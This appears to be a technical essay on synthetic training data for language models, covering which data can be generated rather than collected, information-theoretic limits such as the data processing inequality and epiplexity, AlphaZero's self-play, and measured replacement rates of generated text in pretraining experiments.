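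Data can also be useful without looking real. Kim and colleagues got their best results by inserting generated reasoning into web pages, which made the pages look less like ordinary ones. Other measures that look only at the data have a similar weakness. According to *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026), researchers usually discuss good synthetic data in terms of quality, diversity and complexity, and often optimise for only some of these. A dataset could do well on all three and still leave out what the learner needed to know.

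The third approach treats data as non-synthesisable if collecting them is cheaper than generating them. This morning's thermometer reading would qualify, but so would last year's exam solutions if a lecturer were willing to email them for free, even though a model could easily write equivalents. A worse error is to class data as synthesisable because fake versions are cheaper. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), an article from the news site Transformer, gives the example of finding out which medicines slow ageing, which might take 60 years. Fake trial results would be far cheaper to generate, but nobody could learn from them which medicines work. The definition should first require that generated data teach the learner as much as the real data would, and then use cost to limit the budget.

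### A matter of degree

Generated data often recover most of the benefit of a real dataset without recovering all of it. One way to express this is to compare the score from the real source alone, score(S), with the scores after adding generated data and after using the full real dataset:

share recovered = (score(G) − score(S)) / (score(X) − score(S))

In the spam experiment, this is (0.935 − 0.637) / (0.944 − 0.637), or 97%. The result applies only to one learner and one amount of generated data. It differs from the replacement rate, which is how many fresh real tokens one synthetic token is worth.

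Generated data can also be as useful as real data for training and still be worth combining with them. In *From Word to World* (2025), a model trained on successful attempts at tasks in SciWorld, a text-based science environment. Training on 1,000 attempts made in another model's simulation of SciWorld worked as well as training on 1,000 made in SciWorld itself, but training on 1,000 of each worked better than either set alone. SciWorld is itself a computer program, so this was an easier test than replacing records of a laboratory or a shop.

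Many datasets contain some parts that a model could write and others that it couldn't. For a lift engineer's repair record, a model could explain how a door sensor works, but it probably couldn't supply the fact that this sensor failed after eight months in a damp shaft.

### University physics solutions at three capability levels

One example is a collection of step-by-step solutions to university physics problems, written by lecturers. The goal is to train a small model on them so that it can solve university problems it has not seen.

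*SciBench* (2023) found that GPT-4 correctly answered between 18% and 26% of the problems in each of three physics textbooks. Most of GPT-4's solutions would therefore have taught mistakes to a model trained on them. A developer could have kept only the solutions that matched the answers in the back of the book, but that would have left few for the harder problems. Giving GPT-4 external tools raised its score across physics, chemistry and mathematics from 30% to 43%, so most answers were still wrong. The lecturers' solutions were probably non-synthesisable at GPT-4's level under any reasonable tolerance.

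By 2025 this had largely changed. Bralin and Rebello (2025), in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini 408 problems from a standard first-year textbook and asked for five solutions to each. The model got all five right for 94% of the problems, at a projected cost of about $15 for 2,040 solutions, or less than a cent each. In one failure it calculated the square root of 3.335 × 10^14 as about 5.78 × 10^5 instead of about 1.83 × 10^7, an error a calculator would have caught. The test left out every problem with a figure or table, about a third of those with published answers, so it provides little evidence about problems that depend on a diagram.

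The definition requires a model to solve problems and its solutions to train a learner well. *TIRE* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the second requirement with generators from 2025. A model extracted 3,051 formulas, and the conditions under which they apply, from textbook and exam problems. The pipeline then turned each formula into a tested program, chose physically sensible numbers and ran the program to get the answer. A model wrote a problem around those numbers, and a separate teacher model solved it without seeing the answer. The pipeline kept the solution if its final answer was within 5% of the program's.

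This produced 19,144 problems with solutions, about six per formula. The researchers trained three small models on them and on equal amounts of five existing physics datasets. The new data gave every model its best average score, by 2.2 to 3.6 percentage points. When a model wrote problems and answers directly from the same formulas, without programs, the average score fell by 3.8 points and the score on Olympiad problems fell by 9.3. With a tolerance of two points, whether those data count as replaceable depends on whether programs are used.

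Wu and colleagues did not compare their data with the same number of solutions commissioned from physicists, which the definition requires. They also needed human-written problems to supply the formulas. Even so, their results suggest that by 2025 a developer with a formula collection and a way to run code could replace most text-only textbook solutions for training small models. More advanced teachers did not improve the results. Of the four teachers they tried, the older default produced the best student on average and the recent DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the worst.

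The best models can now solve problems much harder than those in textbooks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web access it still got 92%, which the paper interprets as a sign that it has memorised much of the literature. A model at this level should easily generate solutions to ordinary university problems, and probably to many routine research calculations too. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights are public, solved only 54%. A developer limited to that model would be at a lower capability level and might still need physicists to write the research solutions.

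### Fixed and rising targets

For a fixed target, such as university physics, the set of non-synthesisable data shrinks as models improve. Better models make new procedures for generating data possible, and developers can still use the old ones. The set can grow again if the task depends on facts that change. A model that has to know this year's tax rules needs new information every year, however capable it is.

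Developers also raise their targets. Once a model can solve textbook problems, they want one that can do research. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist reaches a well-defined calculation only late in a project, after constructing a theory, choosing a question to ask of it, and turning that question into something calculable. A developer teaching a model textbook physics in 2023 had little use for detailed records of how good physicists choose questions, but one trying to automate physics research might want thousands of them and may have no good substitute. The amount of non-synthesisable data that developers need can therefore grow even while models learn to generate all the data that earlier targets required.

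Spending patterns are consistent with this. In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson reports that data companies have moved from crowd workers to credentialed experts, and that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. According to the Transformer article, AI companies' spending on outside data rose to billions of dollars a year over the two years to July 2026. But spending only loosely measures what models can't generate, because a company in a hurry may pay for data that it could have generated more slowly.

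AI research can also create a need for training data that doesn't exist yet. Davidson points out that models learned about today's machine-learning techniques from millions of blog posts, tutorials and code files written by people. If an AI system invents a new technique, there will be no such collection for it. The system could write one, with examples of the technique in many settings, but this would take work that developers don't have to do today. Davidson calls this extra work the "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress but not stop it.

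So a forecast that models will soon need no more human data could be right for a fixed list of tasks but wrong for the tasks developers care about by then.

### The circularity argument

Sceptics quoted in the Transformer article argue that current models don't understand messy real-world settings well enough to generate data that capture them, and won't until they have such data. If they are right, data about anything a model does not yet understand are non-synthesisable at its level.

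Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the internet contains descriptions of most jobs and advice about them, but few step-by-step records of people doing the work. Reed compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. A model that doesn't understand a job also can't tell whether its practice material is any good. Reed cites evidence that software maintainers would reject almost half of the bug fixes that automatic graders accept. Other data do not exist until people act, such as customers' responses to a product that isn't yet on sale. Reed doubts that even a very intelligent simulator could predict those responses.

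The argument depends on what "understanding" means. If understanding a problem means being able to solve the whole problem reliably, a model can sometimes write correct training data for problems it doesn't understand. Shin, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) with a very small model that had learned to add numbers of three to seven digits. They made examples of longer sums by joining shorter ones. The model's answers to 11 + 22 and 33 + 44 are 33 and 77, and joining them gives 3377, the correct answer to 1133 + 2244. They trained the model on these longer sums and repeated the process over eight rounds, until it could add numbers of up to 23 digits. When the model trained on its own direct answers to long sums instead, it improved little or not at all.

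The same experiments show how the method can fail. Joining the answers to 11 + 22 and 60 + 45 gives 33105, but 1160 + 2245 is 3405, because a digit has to carry from one block to the next. Unless the researchers removed such cases, progress soon broke down. The model also had to solve the short problems accurately. On a task of finding routes through connected rooms, a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms eventually averaged 80.9% on mazes of two to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% averaged 19.4%.

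A third task was to find the longest run of repeated symbols in a string. Joining short strings never produced a correct example of a run longer than those in the parts, and the model's accuracy fell almost to zero when the true run was three symbols longer than any run in either part. The circularity argument was right in this case, since the model did not learn a pattern that had no correct examples in its generated data. On the addition task, however, the model learned to handle carries between blocks even though the researchers had removed every example of them.

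Larger models have made similar progress. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used maths problems that a model had failed on all 128 attempts. One copy of the model wrote easier practice problems for another, and earned a reward when the second copy improved on the hard ones. The model could write useful practice problems even though it couldn't solve the hard ones. In *SWE-growth* (2026), which used 688 software bugs, a model trained with a teacher's help repaired 20 that neither the teacher nor the untrained model had repaired. Some of the 20 may be luck, since a model that fails to repair a bug once may succeed on another try.

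All these systems had some help from outside the model. Shin and colleagues supplied the rule for joining sums, and the maths experiment measured progress on real problems. Li and colleagues instead repeatedly trained a model to judge answers using its own earlier judgements, with no fixed standard to compare them against. The answers stayed the same, but the judge became stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything.

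The circularity argument therefore fails in general, but it does apply when neither the model's existing knowledge nor its tools can determine what is correct. There are three general ways to avoid the circularity. A model can think for longer, breaking a hard problem into parts it can handle, and then train on the result so that it later needs less time. A checker can pick out the good attempts from many bad ones. If neither works, someone has to make new observations, as in Reed's example of customers and a new product.

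Davidson and Reed disagree about how long those observations would take. Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI systems would have about 300 years of experience of that job. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to gather enough data to begin, and the first attempt to use the data would fail. Self-driving cars, the sceptics' example, have taken decades to develop, which supports Reed on the time needed. But the cars improved by driving on real roads, so the example also shows that new observation can break the circle.

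## Separating what can be computed from what must be observed

Better models will be able to generate some data that today's models can't, such as solutions to harder physics problems, but not next year's rainfall records or the results of most experiments that nobody has run. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, explains why.

### The data processing inequality

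Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that people have collected, and Y whatever a program produces from X. The mutual information I(W;X) is the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the program makes Y from X alone, then

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X)

So nobody can learn more about W from Y than they could have learned from X. Li and colleagues give a short proof, which adds up the information that X and Y together provide about W in two ways:

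I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y)

The bar means "given", so I(W;Y|X) is the information Y adds about W for someone who already has X. This is zero because the program had only X to work from. I(W;X|Y) can't be negative, so I(W;Y) can't exceed I(W;X). Using random numbers may make the program's text more varied, but it doesn't change this result because the numbers are unrelated to W.

The same limit applies to decisions. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) explains that adding noise to an experiment's results cannot lower the Bayes risk, the smallest average loss a decision-maker can achieve using the results.

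If the program is a language model, X includes everything it learned from, as in the working definition.

### A drug trial that nobody has run

Suppose a new drug has a 30% chance of working, given everything known about it, including its chemistry and the animal studies. That leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether it works. A model could write a million realistic trial reports, about 30% of which would show the drug working, but someone who read them all would still have no reason to change the 30% estimate.

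A real trial could change that. If it gives a positive result 90% of the time when a drug works and 5% of the time when it doesn't, a positive result raises the chance that the drug works to 89%, and a negative result lowers it to 4%. On average, the trial removes 0.55 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty.

This assumes that 30% is the best estimate the existing evidence allows. A more capable model might find a problem in the chemistry that researchers had missed and lower the estimate to 10% without new data. But once it has drawn every conclusion the evidence supports, only new observations, such as results from patients, can reduce the uncertainty further.

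*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for maximum likelihood estimation, a standard statistical method. Researchers can't learn more about a drug's effect by adding synthetic patients generated from their own data. If they added 900 synthetic patients to 100 real ones and analysed all 1,000 as real, the reported margin of error would shrink by a factor of about three, but the estimate would be no more accurate. Synthetic patients from another team could add information because they are based on different real patients. To use them, the researchers would need to know how much information the other team's real data held. The proof does not cover synthetic data for training predictive models.

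### Factoring exercises and usable information

The data processing inequality does not account for how hard information is to use. Someone working with pencil and paper would learn something from being told the two prime factors of 36,451,157, even though the number completely determines them and someone with unlimited computing power would learn nothing.

Suppose a model can multiply but can't factor. It chooses two prime numbers, 4,603 and 7,919, multiplies them, and uses the product, 36,451,157, in a factoring exercise. It already has the answer because it started from the factors. It can write any number of these exercises, with numbers of any length, and get every answer right. The model could therefore replace a collection of human-written factoring exercises even if it couldn't solve them.

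Correct exercises do not guarantee that a model will master the skill. A model trained on factoring exercises might learn to factor short numbers and still fail on numbers with 600 digits, because nobody has published a fast way to factor very large numbers on an ordinary computer. More exercises written by people wouldn't help either, since the obstacle is computation, not a lack of data.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a kind of information that depends on what an observer can compute. They let V be the set of predictors available to the observer, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The usable information that X provides about W is then

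I_V(X → W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W|X)

H_V(W) is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve without X, and H_V(W|X) is the lowest it can achieve with X. For example, a network that reads English but can't break codes learns almost nothing from an encrypted letter about an army's plans and much more from the decrypted letter, so decryption increases the usable information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, but *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that the inequality still holds, since processing only makes existing information easier to use.

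A model can sometimes improve in this way by using its own judgement. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that models are often better at recognising good answers than at producing them. They had seven models write 50 answers to each question and keep the one to which the model gave the highest probability. Across six tasks, this often beat the usual method of picking the most probable token at each step. Training some of the models on their selected answers also improved them, without the need to write 50 answers every time. The simplest version of the method works only if the model already produces good answers often enough for some to appear in the sample.

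These results qualify Li and colleagues' criterion that synthetic data can improve a model only if something outside the model adds information. Their proof shows that a model can't learn new facts about the world from its own output, but doesn't rule out that the model can get better at using the information it already has.

### Epiplexity

Usable information measures how well a limited observer can predict something, but not how much the observer had to learn to do so. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this with epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset.

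The definition comes from data compression. One way to send someone a dataset is to send a program that predicts it, followed by the corrections needed to recover the exact data. A better program needs fewer corrections but may be longer itself. The total length in bits is

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data with the help of its predictions. Let P* be the program that gives the smallest total among all programs that can run within a compute limit T. Then

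epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity therefore measures the patterns worth storing in the program, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable at that level of compute. A million digits of 010101... have little of either, since a very short program predicts them perfectly. A million coin tosses have a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict them better than by guessing.

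Encryption software uses pseudorandom generators, which can turn a secret 128-bit key into a million digits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. In standard information theory, the digits contain at most 128 bits of information, because the key determines them all. Their time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, but they have almost no epiplexity, because they contain almost no structure that a fast program could learn.

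Since nobody can search through every possible program, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's file size can greatly overstate what it has learned, especially if the network is large and the dataset small. They use the loss curve instead. At each step, they record the network's loss on new data before training on it, then subtract the final network's loss on the same data:

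S ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_final(Z_i))

Z_i is the data at step i, and P_i is the network at that point. On a graph, the sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. For example, if the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is a triangle of 1 million bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost immediately. The shortest total description within the compute limit is found by varying the size of the network and the amount of training.

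This method is approximate, and the network may not correspond to a program of the estimated length that runs within the compute limit. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, in which they train a student network on data generated by a teacher network and add up the differences between the two networks' predictions. The stricter method takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

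They also derive a formula for data that follow the Chinchilla scaling law. With unlimited compute, the epiplexity of a dataset of D tokens is about b/(1 − b) × B × D^(1−b), where B and b are the constants from the law's data term. For a trillion tokens of text, the formula gives about 11 gigabytes of structure, or 3% of the total information in the dataset, and the rest is detail that the networks can't predict.

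### Experiments on information created by computation

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on cellular automata, programs that repeatedly update a row of black and white cells. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained neural networks to predict how a row of 64 cells would look 48 steps later.

Rule 15 made repetitive patterns that the networks learned almost immediately, so the data had little epiplexity. Rule 30 made patterns that looked random, and the loss did not improve. Rule 54 made structures that moved and collided, and the networks kept getting better at predicting them, which indicates high epiplexity. The three programs were almost identical and took the same amount of compute to run, so the compute used to generate data is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

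A learner can also find more structure in data than there is in the program that generated it. In another experiment with Rule 54, networks that predicted the final row directly seemed to learn how the moving structures behaved, and epiplexity rose with compute. Above a certain budget, networks that also predicted the steps in between did better. They had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly, instead of the longer set of shortcuts that a network needed with less compute, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply.

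In a third experiment, the researchers hid up to five cells of the starting row, so the network had to infer them from the part of the outcome it had already seen. Each extra hidden cell greatly increased the compute needed, and epiplexity rose. The program that generated the data never had to infer them, just as a mystery writer can choose the murderer first while the reader has to deduce who it is. The factoring exercises use the same asymmetry.

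Even the order of the data can matter. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games that listed the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the records harder to predict but raised their epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, the networks that had seen the position first solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and judged more accurately which side was ahead.

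Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not that structure helps with the task. For example, a network can learn a lot of structure from Rule 54 without learning anything about medicine.

### AlphaZero

One of Finzi and colleagues' main puzzles is where AlphaZero's knowledge of chess came from, if processing can't create information. AlphaZero learned without human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any human.

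Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero only the rules. Its network estimates how good each move in a position is and how the game will end. At first these estimates were random. Before each move in a practice game, a search program used the network to explore possible continuations 800 times, then chose a move. The rules determined who had won. Training brought the network's move preferences closer to those of the search, and its predicted results closer to the actual ones. As the network improved, so did the searches, which then produced better training examples.

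AlphaZero trained for nine hours, with 5,000 specialised chips playing the practice games. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, and in a later match of 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. During training it also discovered the 12 openings most popular among human players.

Finzi and colleagues answer that the knowledge came from computation. The rules determine the best move in every position, and a short program could find it by following every possible line of play to the end. Perfect play therefore contains very little information for someone with unlimited computing power. But no real computer can finish that search. AlphaZero did a large but manageable amount of computation and stored the results as patterns that help it judge positions quickly.

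Some of these patterns match human ideas. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from activity inside the network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They turned these into puzzles for four top grandmasters, who chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples. The study was small, and choosing AlphaZero's moves more often doesn't show that the grandmasters would win more games. But it suggests that self-play produced chess knowledge that AlphaZero couldn't have got from human games.

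Few subjects are as easy to learn through simulation as chess. AlphaZero could simulate the game perfectly and always determine who had won. What it learned was also specific to one game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on chess can't play Go well. AlphaZero could discover an opening but not what people call it, because the rules of chess don't determine the name.

### A procedure for sorting data

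The following procedure is a working construction based on the data processing inequality and the research on limited observers. For a given dataset, a forecaster can:

1. Separate the particular facts in the dataset from the general skills it teaches.
2. List what the model already has, including its training data, tools and any known rules.
3. Ask whether someone with unlimited computing power could work out the missing facts or skills from that list. If not, someone has to collect more data, however capable models become.
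4. If so, ask whether models at the expected capability level could produce correct examples, or recognise them, within the budget. If not, better models or more compute may be enough.
5. Decide how accurate the result must be, since a good estimate is sometimes enough.

The table applies this to seven kinds of data.

| Kind of data | Can greater capability alone remove the need to collect it? | What a simulator can do |
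|---|---|---|
| Consequences of known rules | Yes, if the computation is affordable | Replace collected data, if it follows the rules accurately |
| Checkable skills | Often, once tasks and a reliable checker exist | Provide practice, and sometimes the checker |
| Unrecorded human practice | Partly | Provide practice where it models the work accurately |
| Private records | No for the records themselves, sometimes for general patterns | Produce stand-ins for the records |
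| Individual preferences | No, though a better model may need to ask fewer questions | Provide practice conversations |
| Future events | No, unless known laws and existing measurements determine them | Estimate the range of outcomes |
| Unrun experiments | No, unless existing knowledge determines the result | Help researchers choose and design experiments |

Li and colleagues expect the supply of reliable checkers to limit progress on checkable skills. They note that progress is fastest in mathematics, code and formal reasoning, where checkers are easiest to build.

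Unrecorded practice is harder to classify. An experienced lift engineer might recognise a failing bearing by its sound without having written down what to listen for. A capable model might work this out from the physics of bearings, or find its own method if it could try repairs and see which ones worked. The second approach requires data from real lifts, but not recordings of engineers. Neither approach would reveal which minor faults a particular company leaves until the next visit.

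Private records already exist, so the obstacle is permission to use them. An organisation could release synthetic copies, but someone would still need access to the originals to make them. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) also describes a fundamental limit, which better models can't avoid: a synthetic dataset guaranteed to answer too many questions about the originals accurately will compromise privacy.

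A model that knows someone's past choices may predict well whether they will like a film, but sometimes the person has no preference until somebody asks. In an informal discussion of the data processing inequality, *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) observes that "you cannot know about what has not been decided yet."

Some future events, such as eclipses, are consequences of known rules, and astronomers can calculate them centuries ahead. In chaotic systems, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until exact prediction is impossible. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of air movement. Knowing the starting point hardly helped the model predict the state far ahead, but it learned roughly how often the system reaches each possible state. A better weather model might similarly give a good estimate of the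 chance of rain on a date next year without being able to predict whether it will rain.

A simulation computes the consequences of its assumptions. If a programmer simulates a thousand drug trials and assumes that the drug cuts deaths by 20%, the average result will be close to a 20% reduction. If the programmer assumes no effect, the average will be close to zero. A model could learn how to design and analyse trials from these simulations, but not whether the drug works.

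What a model can learn from a simulator also depends on what information the model already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) argues that a risk model can learn from a simulated market crisis if it has only the simulated prices, because it has to find the patterns itself. If it also has the simulator's code, there may be very little left to learn.

Running a simulator longer won't correct a wrong assumption. Li and colleagues point out that random errors in a training signal tend to cancel out, while consistent errors build up. If a simulated factory floor has too little friction, a robot will practise the same mistake in every run until someone measures the real floor.

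## Measuring how much real text generated text can replace

Forecasters need to know how much real text generated data would replace, as well as whether a model could generate it. For ordinary web text, researchers can measure this by training a model on a mixture that includes generated text, then working out how much fresh real text would have produced the same score. This gives the replacement rate, which is the number of fresh real tokens that one synthetic token is worth.

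Published experiments imply rates from about 0.03 to slightly above 1. Most of the experiments were designed to answer other questions, and they differ in what they compared, what they held equal and how they scored the models.

### The substitution test

None of the experiments below has every control a forecaster would want. The following working procedure combines controls from several of them:

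1. Choose a real source, and set aside other real text or real tasks for scoring.
2. Train the same kind of model on the source used once, the source repeated, the source plus text generated from it, generated text alone, and the source plus various amounts of fresh real text.
3. Give the runs with repeated and generated text the same training compute, and count the compute used to generate the text.
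4. Tune the training settings for each run separately.
5. Repeat the test with several model sizes and several amounts of generated text.

The runs with fresh text show what score each amount of real text produces. Let U be the number of real tokens in the source and G the number of generated tokens. Let F be the number of real tokens that, used once, would match the score of the source plus the generated text. Then

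replacement rate = (F − U) / G

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) uses the same formula for repeated tokens. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) applies a similar measure, called "token effectiveness", to both repeats and paraphrases.

All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Training data | Training tokens | Score |
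|---|---|---|
| Source used once | 10 billion | 50 |
| Source used four times | 40 billion | 52 |
| Source plus 30 billion generated tokens | 40 billion | 54 |
| Generated text alone | 40 billion | 49 |
| Source plus 4 billion fresh tokens | 14 billion | 52 |
| Source plus 10 billion fresh tokens | 20 billion | 54 |
| Source plus 30 billion fresh tokens | 40 billion | 58 |

Adding 30 billion generated tokens gives the same score as adding 10 billion fresh ones, so the replacement rate is (20 − 10) / 30, or one third. The 30 billion repeated tokens are equivalent to 4 billion fresh ones, a rate of 0.13. So a developer who would otherwise have repeated the source gains the equivalent of 6 billion fresh tokens, not 10 billion, by generating text.

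The generated text also closes half the gap between 50 and 58, even though each token is worth only a third of a fresh one, because the first few billion extra tokens raise the score more than later ones do. Synthetic data can therefore have "recovered half the benefit" of real data even when its replacement rate is well below one half.

In this example, generated text is useful as a supplement to the source, but training on it alone does worse than a single pass over the source, even with four times as many tokens.

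The gain in source efficiency is the rate times the number of generated tokens per real token, plus 1. Here that is (1/3 × 3) + 1, or 2.

Generating text can take a lot of compute. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimates that rewriting takes about 4 operations per parameter of the rewriting model for each token, 2 to read the original and 2 to write the new version. Training takes 6. If the two models are the same size, generating the 30 billion tokens in the example adds 50% to the compute for the 40-billion-token training run. So for a comparison at equal total compute, the model that repeats the source should get six passes over it instead of four.

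### Repetition as the baseline

Repeated text needs no preparation, so generated text is only worth making if it does better than repetition. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, and that further passes helped less and less. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which reuses their results, lists models of up to 8.7 billion parameters. Under the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains, no number of passes can make a source worth more than a fixed multiple of its size in fresh text.

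Under that formula, repeating text never does harm, but later experiments found that it can. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The penalty grows faster than the number of repeats and faster than the ratio of model size to unique text.

Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated data directly, mainly with models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half a fresh token after four or five passes when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. In about a quarter of the runs they could check, the model ended up worse than after a single pass.

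Larger models stop benefiting from repeated text after fewer passes. With the same unique text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A rule of thumb such as "text can be used for four passes without loss" therefore depends on the size of the model and the amount of text available.

If researchers badly tune the run that repeats real text, generated text will look better than it is. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) improved training on 200 million tokens without any rewritten text. It combined repetition and larger models with stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising, and ensembling, which averages the predictions of several models. Together, these methods needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline to reach the same loss.

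Kim and colleagues got gains of 1.48 to 1.80 times over a well-tuned single model by rewriting the same amount of text, and rewriting also helped ensembles. The loss that ensembles approached as they added more models fell by at least 0.12 when the models trained on generated text, except when that text came from an earlier model of the same kind that was trained on the same data and wrote without a source document. Rewriting therefore seems to provide a benefit that averaging more models can't.

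### The generator's own training data

The main problem with these experiments is that the generator usually adds knowledge from its own, much larger training data, so they do not hold the source fixed.

One of Roberts and colleagues' experiments shows how large this effect could be. They trained one model with 22 billion parameters on original educational web pages alone, and another of the same size with 32% of its training tokens drawn from rewrites by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that had trained on 11 trillion tokens. They tested both on 16 collections of real text and measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text (lower is better). The average was 1.061 without rewrites and 0.983 with them.

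A third of that improvement came from one collection of computer code, where the figure fell from 1.106 to 0.694. On C4, a collection of ordinary English web pages, the figure rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.828. SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of code and maths, and the educational pages contained less high-quality material of either kind. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the student was learning code "by proxy" from the rewriter. This is useful to a developer who has such a rewriter, but it doesn't show that educational web pages can replace code.

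The same problem affects the test of real and generated text in *BeyondWeb*, by DatologyAI, which sells data curation. Each model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. The average score on 14 benchmarks was 46.2% with entirely fresh text and 45.5% with 10 billion real tokens used twice. The score returned to 46.2% when the second pass was replaced with 10 billion tokens that Llama 3.1 8B generated by continuing the real text.

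This implies a replacement rate of about 1. As a precaution, DatologyAI used only the second half of each paragraph as the source, so that Llama could not reproduce the missing half from memory. But the company acknowledges that Llama had seen far more than 20 billion tokens and might have added knowledge of its own. Repetition and fresh text also differed by only 0.7 points, so an error of a few tenths would change the rate considerably.

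One way to limit outside knowledge in generated text is to train the generator to stay faithful to its source. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* describes SynPro, a method that rewards the generator for doing this. The training raised the share of question-and-answer rewrites that a judging model rated faithful from 35% to 96%. For a model with 400 million parameters, SynPro made 0.8 billion real tokens as useful as 34.1 billion fresh ones, compared with 13.8 billion without the faithfulness reward.

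Straying from the source did harm in this experiment, but the generator had only about 1 billion parameters, and much of what it added was probably wrong. A generator with more knowledge might add facts that help.

Training the generator on the source alone would be better still. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025). They found pairs of related documents within the source, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and trained a model to write one document from the other. They then used that model to generate new documents. With 50 billion real tokens and a budget of 1 trillion training tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on both real and generated text did better than one that repeated the real text 20 times. It also closed a significant part of the gap between the repetition model and one with access to up to 20 times as much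 unique text. The models trained on equal numbers of tokens, so the comparison leaves out the compute used to train and run the generator.

Roberts and colleagues ran a similar test but counted the resources used for rewriting. They started with 5 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each target model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over those pages, then used 7 million tokens of examples from GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, to teach it to follow rewriting instructions. The rewriter could have learned some facts from those examples, but not many.

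For every size of target model, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of real and rewritten text beat the best result from repeating the real text. The best share of rewrites rose with compute. For the largest model, it was 13% with enough compute for three passes over the source and 71% with enough for 24. Rewrites helped with maths and code at every budget, but repetition alone did better on question-answering tests at budgets of up to six passes.

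This is the best evidence that rewriting a source gets more out of it than repeating it does, even when the generator has almost no other information. But because the comparison was with repetition, it doesn't show how many fresh tokens the rewrites could replace. The compute budget also left out training the rewriter.

### Why the measured rates differ

The rates in this table follow from each experiment's published numbers.

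| Experiment | Generator's outside knowledge | Matched on | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Unlimited compute for both | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* | A 1-billion-parameter model trained to be faithful | Each run trained until it stopped improving | 0.7 to 1.1, including repeats |
| *BeyondWeb*, plain continuation | Llama 3.1 8B | Training tokens | About 1 |
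| Yang and colleagues, bootstrapped pretraining | No outside teacher | Training tokens | Better than repetition, worse than fresh text |
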